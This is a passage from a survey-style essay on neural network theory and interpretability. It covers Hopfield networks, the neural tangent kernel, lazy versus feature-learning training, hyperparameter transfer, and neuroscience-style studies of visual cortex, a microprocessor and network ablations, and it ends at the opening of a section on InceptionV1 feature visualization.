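Two units that agree in most patterns therefore push each other towards agreement. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and repeatedly sets each unit, one at a time, to the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Hopfield showed that a quantity resembling the energy of a magnet never rises during this process, so the network must settle.

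The number of random patterns the network can hold is limited by interference between them. When a network of N units is showing one of its p patterns, that pattern contributes 1 to each unit's weighted sum, in the right direction, and the other patterns contribute random noise with a standard deviation of √(p/N). With 1,000 units and 138 patterns this is 0.37, so the noise outweighs the signal in only about 0.4% of units. But those units then take the wrong value and add noise to the others, and the errors may die out or spread.

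In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated how many patterns a Hopfield network with infinitely many units can store, using methods that physicists had developed for disordered magnets. Up to about 0.138 patterns per unit, the network recalls a pattern with fewer than 2% of its units wrong, but beyond that, recall collapses. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 patterns. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated that the best possible weights could store two random patterns per unit, without having to find those weights.

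Simon and colleagues count this work among the precursors of their own, and Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. The work explains the capacity of one kind of network very well, but the weights in Hopfield's network come from a formula, whereas a deep network's weights come from training, in which every change affects the later ones.

### The neural tangent kernel

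Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a limit in which training can be solved too. They started with how correcting the network on one example changes its output for another.

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let g_p(x) be its slope with respect to parameter p, i.e. how fast the output rises if that parameter grows slightly. Suppose the network trains on one example x′ whose right answer is y′. With a learning rate of η, gradient descent changes parameter p by

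η × (y′ − f(x′)) × g_p(x′)

This changes the output for x by about g_p(x) times as much. Adding up the effects of all the parameters, the output for x changes by about

η × (y′ − f(x′)) × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = Σ g_p(x) g_p(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly a correction on x′ carries over to x.

The result is only approximate because the slopes change as the parameters move. If they kept their starting values, the network would be

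f(x) = starting output + Σ g_p(x) × (change in parameter p)

This is the linearized network. It can still be a complicated function of x, but it depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum. Its error therefore forms a bowl, as in a network without hidden units, so gradient descent cannot get stuck.

A fixed kernel makes it possible to calculate the whole course of training. Suppose two training images each have a kernel value of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other, and the training steps are very small. If the network's errors on the two images are both 1, correcting one error also reduces the other, and both shrink at a rate of 2 + 1 = 3. If the errors are 1 and −1, the corrections partly cancel and the rate is 2 − 1 = 1. After one unit of time, 5% of the error remains in the first case and 37% in the second. Any other pair of errors is a mixture of these two, so the network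 learns what the images have in common before it learns what distinguishes them. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, since the parts that a network learns slowly are often mostly noise.

The final prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training images. If the right answers in the example are 1 and −1, and the outputs start at zero, the weights are 1 and −1. A new image with kernel values of 1.5 and 1 gets an output of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

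### Why the kernel stays fixed

In an ordinary network the slopes change during training, and the kernel changes with them. Jacot and colleagues proved that this stops happening when the layers are infinitely wide. A network with one input and one hidden layer of n units shows why:

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ v_i σ(u_i x)

The u's and v's are random starting weights with a typical size of 1. A sum of n random terms grows roughly as √n, so dividing by √n keeps the output about the same size as n increases.

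Every slope now contains a factor of 1/√n, so the product of two slopes contains 1/n. This makes the kernel an average over the n units, which depends less on chance as n grows. With infinitely many units, the kernel is the same for every random start.

Suppose that n is 10,000 and training has to raise the output by 1. Each slope is about 0.01, so moving each weight by about 0.01 in the right direction is enough, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The weights, and therefore the kernel, change by only about 1%. With a million units, they would change by about 0.1%. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel does not change at all, although the output changes as much as the task requires.

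Jacot and colleagues checked this in simulations. In a four-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps, while with 10,000 units it stayed almost fixed. Their proof made the layers infinitely wide one after another and covered a limited training time. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved a version for layers of equal, finite width and unlimited training. Their version requires enormous widths. Even the guarantee that the starting kernel is close to its limit requires 16 times the width each time the permitted error is halved.

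### What the kernel explained

The theory answered two open questions, at least for infinitely wide networks. Rumelhart and colleagues had found that gradient descent rarely got stuck, and Zhang and colleagues had found that it could fit even random labels, but neither group could explain why. With a fixed kernel, training shrinks every error to zero for any labels, as long as no combination of errors has a shrinkage rate of zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds for networks with at least one hidden layer if the inputs all have the same length and the units' nonlinear function is not a polynomial.

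*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls the theory of very wide networks one of the most successful tools for analysing how networks train and generalize. It also credits the theory with reviving the study of kernel regression, the older statistical method that a network turns into in the wide limit. According to Simon and colleagues, the average test error of a linearized network can be predicted accurately, and such networks show double descent and scaling laws.

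This is the kind of structural account that had been missing. It derives a network's final predictions from its architecture, its random initial weights and its training. It was not yet clear whether the networks people use in practice behave this way.

### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, doubted it. They pointed out that a fixed kernel is a matter of scale rather than of width, and that almost any model can be made to have one. A model with two parameters is enough to see this:

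f = uv

The slope of the output is v with respect to u and u with respect to v, so the kernel is u² + v². Suppose training has to raise the output by 1. In the first row of the table, we subtract the starting output of 100 so that the model begins at zero. In the second row, the starting output is only 0.0001, which is too small to matter.

| Starting weights | Kernel at the start | Weights at the end | Kernel at the end |
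|---|---|---|---|
| u = v = 10 | 200 | 10.05 | 202 |
| u = v = 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1 | 2 |

From the large start, the kernel changes by 1%, so replacing the model with its linearized version would make no noticeable difference. From the small start, the kernel grows 10,000-fold. Chizat and colleagues call the first kind of training lazy, because the weights hardly move. Their formula for predicting it multiplies the distance to the target by the model's curvature, then divides by the squared length of the model's list of slopes. Training is lazy if the result is far below 1. Here the curvature is 1, so the result is 1/200 = 0.005 for the large start and about 5,000 for the small one.

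From the large start, the error shrinks at a steady rate of about 200, but from the small start it barely changes at first because the kernel is tiny. With very small steps, the output from the small start takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, then only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. If the target is 2 instead of 1, the output gets halfway in 2.5 units instead of 4.6. A deep network whose units only add can behave like a collection of such products, and Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that it learns the patterns in its data one after another, strongest first.

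More seriously, lazy training can keep a network's hidden units from learning features, meaning that they don't come to respond to what matters for the task. Chizat and colleagues trained networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. When the starting weights were small, the trained network's hidden units turned until they lined up with the teacher's three. When the starting weights were large, training was lazy. The network fitted the training examples just as well, but its hidden units stayed about where they were, so it had only found a suitable combination of the random features it started with. With 100 inputs, it also did worse on new examples than the network with small starting weights.

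### Testing the kernel on photographs

Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They found an efficient way to calculate the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, but the computation is still large. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make about 1.25 billion pairs, and for each pair the method compares every position in one image with every position in the other. They compared the kernel with ordinary networks of the same design, leaving out batch normalization, dropout and altered images to keep the comparison fair. Some designs included pooling, which here means averaging each detected pattern over the whole image before the final layer.

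| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel classified 77.43% of test images correctly, 10 points better than any earlier method with a fixed kernel but 5.5 points below the matching network. The kernel did better than the network in the shallowest designs, but the three-layer network without pooling never fit its training data, so that comparison overstates the kernel's advantage. The kernel also benefited much less from depth. Without pooling, the network gained almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while the kernel gained nothing.

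Chizat and colleagues found a much larger gap. Two standard image networks, widened and trained normally, scored 89.7% and 91.0% on CIFAR-10. Trained lazily, they scored 61.7% and 56.7%, well below older methods that use hand-designed or random features. But the lazy networks also classified only 61% and 55% of their own training images correctly, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a numerical problem in which some errors shrink extremely slowly. Their results therefore show that lazy training works badly for these networks, but those of Arora and colleagues are a better guide to how well the kernel can perform when solved exactly.

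The theory's shortcoming was more serious than a gap of 5.5 points may sound, because it left out the changes in hidden layers that developers rely on all the time. They train a network on a large collection of text or images and then reuse its hidden layers for other tasks, which would be pointless if those layers stayed as they were at the random start. Fine-tuning, i.e. training an already trained model a little further, may be an exception, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are close to linearized during this later stage.

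### A limit in which features change

Arora and colleagues concluded from the gap that finite width has benefits. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) instead attributed the gap to theorists taking the wrong limit.

Suppose the output in the earlier example is divided by n instead of √n. With 10,000 units, each slope is then about 0.0001, so raising the output by 1 requires each weight to move by about 1, as much as its own size. The learning rate has to increase in proportion to n to allow such large moves. The hidden units now change substantially however wide the network is. The starting output also shrinks to zero as n grows, because the random terms cancel. Several groups had studied this limit for networks with one hidden layer before Yang and Hu worked out a version for deep ones.

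They also considered every way of scaling the weights, their starting sizes and the learning rate by powers of the width. Some choices make the network's values grow without bound as it widens, and others leave it unable to learn. They proved that each of the rest leads either to a limit in which the features change or to a limit with a fixed kernel, but never both. The default settings in deep learning software lead to a fixed kernel when the learning rate is low enough to keep the network's values bounded.

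Yang and Hu tested the new limit on Word2Vec, which gives each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The lists for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but in the new limit the cities separated from the states. Infinitely wide networks in the new limit also did better than finite ones, whose results approached theirs as width increased. The same happened on a second task, learning to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples. This suggests that infinite width had not been the problem. But Yang and Hu did not make this comparison for the deep image networks that Arora and colleagues had studied, so their results do not prove that the 5.5 points came from the choice of limit.

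The new limit is harder to use because the result of training no longer follows from a single fixed table of kernel values. Researchers can still describe the limit exactly by tracking how the values in each layer are distributed.

### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

Yang and Hu's work had a practical use that the kernel theory did not. Before training a network, people have to choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. They usually try many combinations, but training a very large language model hundreds of times is too expensive. They can try the combinations on a small model and copy the best one to the large model, but with the usual scaling this often fails.

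In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues widened a simple image network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the small network's best rate gave very bad results on the large one. This happens because some layers learn too fast as the width grows. For example, a network with one input and one hidden layer of linear units has the output Σ v_i u_i x. The first training step adds a multiple of each u_i to the matching v_i, which adds the same multiple of Σ u_i² to the output. That sum has one positive term per unit, so it is about 100 for 100 units and about 10,000 for 10,000 units. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network keeps the output from exploding, but then other layers, such as the one that represents words in a language model, hardly learn.

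The remedy is to scale each layer separately. With plain gradient descent, researchers multiply the first layer's learning rate by the width, leave the middle layers' rates unchanged, and divide the output layer's rate by the width. They also start the output layer with smaller weights. The best overall learning rate then stays almost the same for all widths, so they can search for it on a narrow network.

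In the largest test, the team searched for training settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. The search used 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The resulting model performed better than the published GPT-3 of the same size and about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter version.

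Part of that improvement may have had other causes. For comparison, the team retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with the original settings, but discovered afterwards that this copy represented word positions differently. They also had to train their own model with more precise arithmetic because it kept failing numerically, and they lacked the resources to repeat the comparison at the same precision. Their model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for the retrained copy, but it is unclear how much of this difference came from the settings.

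A smaller experiment on translating German into English is more convincing. Settings copied from a network a quarter as wide made training diverge under the usual scaling, but worked under the new one. They gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 35.00 from tuning the full network directly with the same amount of computing. But the method does not work for settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout, and the best size for the starting weights did not transfer well between networks of different depth.

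Copying settings from a small model to a large one is useful only if their best settings are nearly the same and the large model performs better. The theory implies that both the best settings and the performance approach a limit as the width grows, but it does not explain why the settings get close to their limit at much smaller widths than performance does. *Tensor Programs V* leaves this as a puzzle. Simon and colleagues mention later work in which a few statistics of the network settle down quickly with width and roughly determine the best settings, but they still consider the question open.

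### The case for a learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that work like this is growing into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. Arthur Jacot is one of the 14 authors. The theory would predict averages, and experiments would decide whether it is right. They give five lines of evidence:

- **Solvable cases.** Theorists can calculate the whole course of training for some simple networks, including linearized ones and those whose units only add.
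- **Limits.** Infinite width separates lazy training from feature learning, and theorists have begun to study infinite depth in the same way.
- **Simple laws.** Scaling laws and the edge of stability are regularities that hold for many networks.
- **Hyperparameters.** Theory can separate the effects of some settings from one another, which is how settings can transfer between widths.
- **Universal behaviour.** Different networks often arrive at similar results. For example, two image generators with different architectures can produce almost the same picture from the same random noise.

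Each solvable case leaves out one of the two kinds of nonlinearity found in real networks. A network whose units only add is nonlinear in its weights but can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, while a linearized network can compute complicated functions but is linear in its weights. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general solvable model with both kinds of nonlinearity. They also note that whether networks seem to represent their inputs similarly depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

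Their argument from limits assumes that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather forecast computed on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. They call this the discretization hypothesis, and say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if there were no other way to get that benefit. Arora and colleagues thought they had seen such a benefit in 2019, but Yang and Hu's results made this much less likely.

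Simon and colleagues also answer several objections, including that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that the field now has far more researchers, that it has far more examples of successful networks to study, and that experiments are quick and cheap. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't show that the progress will produce a single theory. Much of what they describe was already true in 2018, when the kernel seemed like the answer to many people.

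Theorists are criticized for understanding only networks that are very primitive compared with large language models. They reply that partial theories are useful long before anyone has a complete one. Their example of hyperparameter transfer supports this well, but their example of scaling laws supports it less, because researchers found those laws by measurement and still disagree about why they hold.

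Others object that a theory of weights and averages is too far removed from what a model does, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues agree that it is far removed. They add psychology, which stands for the study of a network's abilities and goals, to their comparison with physics and biology, and say that all three are probably necessary. That is reasonable, but it means that even a complete learning mechanics would not show what a particular chatbot is likely to do.

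They also consider whether AI will work out the theory before people do. They think AI is unlikely to do so suddenly and alone, and they expect human experts to stay involved. But AI's ability to do this kind of work is improving very quickly, and the forecast looks less safe now than it did in April. Their better argument is that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand themselves, whether people or AI discover it.

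The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. For example, one can use the kernel to calculate what an infinitely wide network will learn from any set of labels, including random ones. But whether the network will then recognise a new photograph of a cat depends on how cats look in photographs, which cannot be worked out from any property of the network. Simon and colleagues reply that both theories are needed and that their programme includes both, but they describe the theory of data mostly through questions, such as which statistics of the data a network uses and whether these change during training.

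## Neuroscience as a model: visual cortex and a test on a microprocessor

Simon and colleagues compare the study of trained networks to biology. Convolutional networks like AlexNet have a closer link to biology, because part of their design comes from research on how animals see. Neuroscientists later used such networks to predict the activity of brain cells. Two neuroscientists also tested their field's methods on a computer chip, where they could check the answers.

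### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, responded to such an edge anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the brain builds the complex responses from the simple ones. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) recounts that later modellers supposed that higher visual areas repeat this step.

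A row of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light, can illustrate the idea. Each simple unit is connected to two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of −1 on the left one and 1 on the right one. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the five simple units output 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, they output 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A complex unit that takes the largest output of the first three simple units gives 1 both times, so it detects the edge but not its exact position.

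In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima stacked several such pairs of layers in a network called the Neocognitron, in which later units detected combinations of the patterns that earlier units had found. Convolutional networks kept this hierarchy, the small patches, and the alternation between detecting a pattern and tolerating shifts. Fukushima also gave the same weights to all units that detect one pattern in different places, as AlexNet's designers later did. This was an engineering convenience, since each brain cell has its own connections and no known way to copy another cell's.

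The Neocognitron learned without labels, by strengthening the connections of whichever unit responded most to a pattern. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout to read handwritten digits. Backpropagation did not come from the study of the visual cortex. It sends each error signal back through the same weights that carried the activity forward, and nobody has shown that the brain does this. The network therefore resembled the visual cortex in its wiring, but it was unclear whether its units would also respond like brain cells.

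### Predicting cells in a monkey's brain

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues tested this on two macaques. They showed the monkeys 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects on unrelated backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects, and from 128 sites in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input.

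The researchers then ran the same images through thousands of convolutional networks. For each recording site, they found the weighted sum of a network's output units that best matched the site's responses to some of the images. They used this sum to predict the site's responses to other images. The network's neural score is the share of the variation in a typical site's responses that the prediction explains, after allowing for noise.

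The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the patches, but their weights were random. Yamins and colleagues measured recognition accuracy by training a simple classifier on each network's outputs. Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, accuracy and neural score had a correlation of 0.55. Among 2,043 networks from a search for high accuracy, the correlation was 0.78, so accuracy accounted for about 61% of the variance in neural score. The search did not use the recordings, yet its best networks predicted the cells' responses as well as the best ones from a separate search for high neural score.

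They went on to build a four-layer network that recognised objects about as well as people do. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the variance in IT responses, almost twice as much as the best earlier model, and its third layer explained 51.7% of the variance in V4 responses. A hypothetical model given the category of every image predicted IT less well than the network did, and V4 hardly at all, so the network's fit was not just because both it and the cells distinguish categories.

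Yamins and colleagues concluded that the need to recognise objects had shaped these brain areas. If so, that helps explain why the cells respond as they do, but not how they produce their responses. The method uses only the numbers a network produces, so any other network that produced the same numbers would get the same score. The two XOR networks from the beginning have different structures, but they would predict each other perfectly on the task's four cases. A network with a high neural score therefore gives a functional account of the brain, but people don't understand the network used here either. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the approach "effectively swaps one black box (the visual system) with another".

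Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that scientists want to understand the brain, not the model, and that a model that is hard to understand can still help them do so. This is a fair point, because a network is a much easier black box to study than a monkey's brain. Researchers can record every unit and repeat any experiment. But as Crook and Kästner accept, researchers still have to interpret the network, even if it scores highly.

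### More accurate networks, but not better models

If the correlation had continued to hold, neuroscientists could have waited for engineers to build better networks. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) gave an early sign that it would not hold, noting that some networks with close to 75% accuracy on ImageNet were only mediocre at matching primates' behaviour.

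Linsley and colleagues then compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that the more accurate networks predicted IT cells less well. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the cells as well as one with 84.9%. The recordings also indicated which parts of an image excited the cells. The cells responded strongly to faces, other objects and context associated with faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background. The study used only 14 images per monkey, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reported the same reversal on a standard set of recordings. Networks predicted the cells better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variance, and worse beyond that.

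Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau instead of a fall. They trained over 600 networks and fitted formulas for how well these matched the brain and primates' behaviour:

brain match = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behaviour match = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations raises the brain match only from 0.42 to 0.45, but the behaviour match from 0.39 to 0.54. Linsley and colleagues compared ready-made networks that differed in many ways at once, whereas Gokce and Schrimpf varied size and data separately, so the plateau Gokce and Schrimpf found is probably the better guide to the effect of scale. On either account, a network's answers can become more like a primate's without its internal activity becoming more similar too.

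In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (November 2026), Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf extended the comparison to eight sets of recordings, including human brain scans, and found a plateau in all of them. Training the networks further on brain recordings usually helped, but only moderately. The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the weighted sums, which leaves the network unchanged. A neural score therefore depends heavily on how much data the researchers had for the fit. Networks with very different designs also had similar scores, so the score is little help in judging which design is closer to the brain's.

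Even the hierarchy that Fukushima took from Hubel and Wiesel may not be needed to predict brain activity well. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on scans of human visual areas. A network with a separate branch for each area could predict this activity without arranging its representations in a hierarchy.

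### The critique by Bowers and colleagues

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, objected to ranking networks by prediction. Suppose a brain cell responds to round shapes and a network's unit responds to the colour orange. If the test images are photographs of oranges and bananas, the unit predicts the cell's response perfectly. A line drawing of an orange would reveal the difference, because the cell would respond and the unit would not. Psychologists design experiments like this to separate possible causes. The main public ranking, Brain-Score, includes data from a study that compared photographs with line drawings, but it averages the two together, which loses the comparison. When Bowers and colleagues looked at such controlled experiments, they found that networks accounted for almost none of the results.

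The journal published replies alongside the article. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework that can cover human cognition broadly as well as single psychological findings. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, largely accepted the article's criticisms but thought that better data and learning algorithms would help. They had some evidence for this from the study of 135 networks, in which the team had also trained six networks to rely on the parts of each image that people had marked as important for recognising the object. These six predicted the responses of IT cells better than any of the others.

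That experiment partly answers the objection, because it changed which features the networks used and then measured the effect. The 2026 study doesn't address it, because it still averages predictions over all the images. By 2025 Linsley and colleagues had moved closer to the critics, arguing that vision science should develop its own networks and stop relying on progress in AI.

### Three games on a 6502 chip

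This work is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a program that simulates each one. Jonas and Kording ran the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and treated each game as a behaviour.

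Any student of computer engineering can learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and moves on to the next. The part that does arithmetic contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would produce a description like this.

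| Method | Result on the chip | Known design |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type, though some groups do share a role |
| Destroying one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Tuning curves (activity plotted against a property of the picture) | A few transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
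| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links between parts, some missing or false | Engineers know all the links |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but say little about what the chip computes |

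Destroying transistors, which corresponds to studying brain damage, gave the most misleading results. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and losing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. But 186 transistors were each necessary for exactly one game, so a researcher might have wrongly concluded that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong.

Binary addition shows how such a result can arise. In binary, 1 is 01, 2 is 10 and 3 is 11. Adding 1 and 2 requires no carrying, but adding 1 and 1 requires carrying a digit from the right column to the left. If a broken transistor prevents carrying, a game that only needs sums without carrying will start normally, while a game that needs carrying will fail. The transistor then appears to be specific to the second game, although its function is to carry digits.

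The complete wiring diagram made it possible to simulate the chip and reproduce its behaviour, but it didn't show how the chip works. Similarly, someone who has a neural network's weights can run the network without understanding how it works.

A reader might object that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain, because brains are noisy, do many things in parallel, can often compensate for damage, and evolved instead of being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording acknowledged these differences but argued that most of them should make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of transistor instead of hundreds of kinds of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can record everything.

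That answers the objection about noise and size, but not the objection about the games. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the program held in memory, and the same transistors could run a spreadsheet, so looking for the game in the transistors was bound to fail. A brain doesn't separate program from hardware so cleanly, because much of what an animal has learned is in the connections between its cells. Jonas and Kording conceded that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Their study is good evidence that these methods can produce convincing results without an explanation, but it doesn't show how often this happens with brains. A trained neural network is a fairer test, since what it has learned is in its weights and experimenters still have full access to it.

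### Deleting units from a network

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did a similar experiment on image networks. They deleted a unit by fixing its output at zero. (In convolutional networks, they deleted all the units that share one set of weights.)

Morcos and colleagues first compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on partly or wholly random ones. As they deleted more units, the networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy on the training images sooner. The researchers had expected this, because memorizing unrelated facts takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to damage what it has learned. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on true labels, the five that generalized best also withstood deletion better than the five that generalized worst.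 In another group of 192, resistance to deletion had a correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Measuring this resistance could therefore help researchers choose between networks without using test images.

They then asked which units matter most. Researchers had often searched networks for units that respond to one class of object, such as a "cat unit", because these are easy to describe. Morcos and colleagues measured this selectivity as

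(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and b is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that averages 5 and 4 scores 0.11.

Deleting highly selective units did no more harm than deleting others. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from deleting it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so more selective units tended to matter less. Batch normalization, which usually improves accuracy, made units less selective. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, much like studying the microprocessor through the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness.

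The warning is justified, but it has limits. The studies behind it measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects curves would respond to many classes and get a low score, even if the network depended on it. A low score can also mean that a unit responds to several unrelated things, as some units in the InceptionV1 network do. Deleting one unit at a time can also miss units that matter. If two units both signal "cat", the network may still work when either one is deleted but fail when both are.

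### Is the training code enough?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what these lines do and can adapt them to new problems. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that, at least for now, people should look for understanding in a network's architecture, its measure of error and its learning rule rather than in its trained weights. They recommended that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn.

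Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any small number of rules leaves a great deal to learn. They think recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network that relies on such facts has to store them, and attempts to compress ImageNet networks had mostly stopped at about 100,000 parameters.

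They also rejected the hope that a few averages could describe a trained network the way temperature and pressure describe a gas. Averages work for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. This does not rule out the theory that Simon and colleagues want, because that theory uses averages to describe training rather than the trained network.

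Lillicrap and Kording are surely right that most of the information in a trained network comes from its data. But people don't necessarily understand code just because it is short. Batch normalization takes two lines of code, and researchers were still arguing about why it works years after it came into wide use. The code also leaves out too much. Zhang and colleagues used the same code to train a network that recognised new images and one that memorised random labels. The explanation could include the data, but Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody can take in a million images. Dean Pomerleau had both the code and the data for his self-steering van, and he still did not know that it was following the grass.

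The best answer to Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about trained networks is that they ask too much of an explanation. They want a description that would let someone write a capable network directly, without training it, and such a description would have to contain all the facts about balloons. But a person can understand how a library's catalogue works without having read the books. Simon and colleagues similarly say of their own theory that a map at full resolution would be as large as the world and of little use. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a description that leaves things out may help with prediction, but they don't count it as understanding how the network does a complex task.

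This answer depends on trained networks containing something like a catalogue of parts that do recognisable jobs and combine in regular ways. NETtalk's stable groupings of letters and sounds gave some reason to hope that they do. But a large image network could store a vast number of facts in either an orderly or a disorderly way, so an argument about compression can't settle the question, and someone would have to examine the network's units.

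## InceptionV1: reading one network neuron by neuron

Researchers have probably studied the individual units of InceptionV1 more than those of any other image network. Google built it under the name GoogLeNet and won the 2014 ImageNet contest with it. Chris Olah and his colleagues, first at Google and later at OpenAI, worked out what many of its units respond to and how the weights between them produce those responses. They also found units they couldn't make sense of. Their explanation for these units influenced how people studied language models for years, but in October 2026 one of the group argued that it was wrong.

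### Drawing what a unit detects

The photographs that activate a unit most can suggest what it detects. But if they all show dogs on grass, the unit may be responding to the dogs or to the grass. Feature visualization can separate the two by building an image from scratch. Unlike training, it keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, step by step, to raise the unit's activity.

The edge detector from the row of six pixels has a weight of −1 on the left pixel and 1 on the right one. If both pixels start at a grey 0.5, the unit's output is 0. The slopes are −1 and 1, so a step of 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.4 and 0.6. After five steps they reach 0 and 1, which is the sharpest edge the pixels can show.

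This is much harder for units in later layers. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert started from random noise and at first got images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excited the unit. They did not fully understand why, but part of the reason seems to be that some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, so the signals passed back through them reach the pixels unevenly.

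The remedy is to restrict the image. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes the fine patterns, but also discourages real edges. Shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly before each step works well, because only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Adding a second network that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which network a detail came from.

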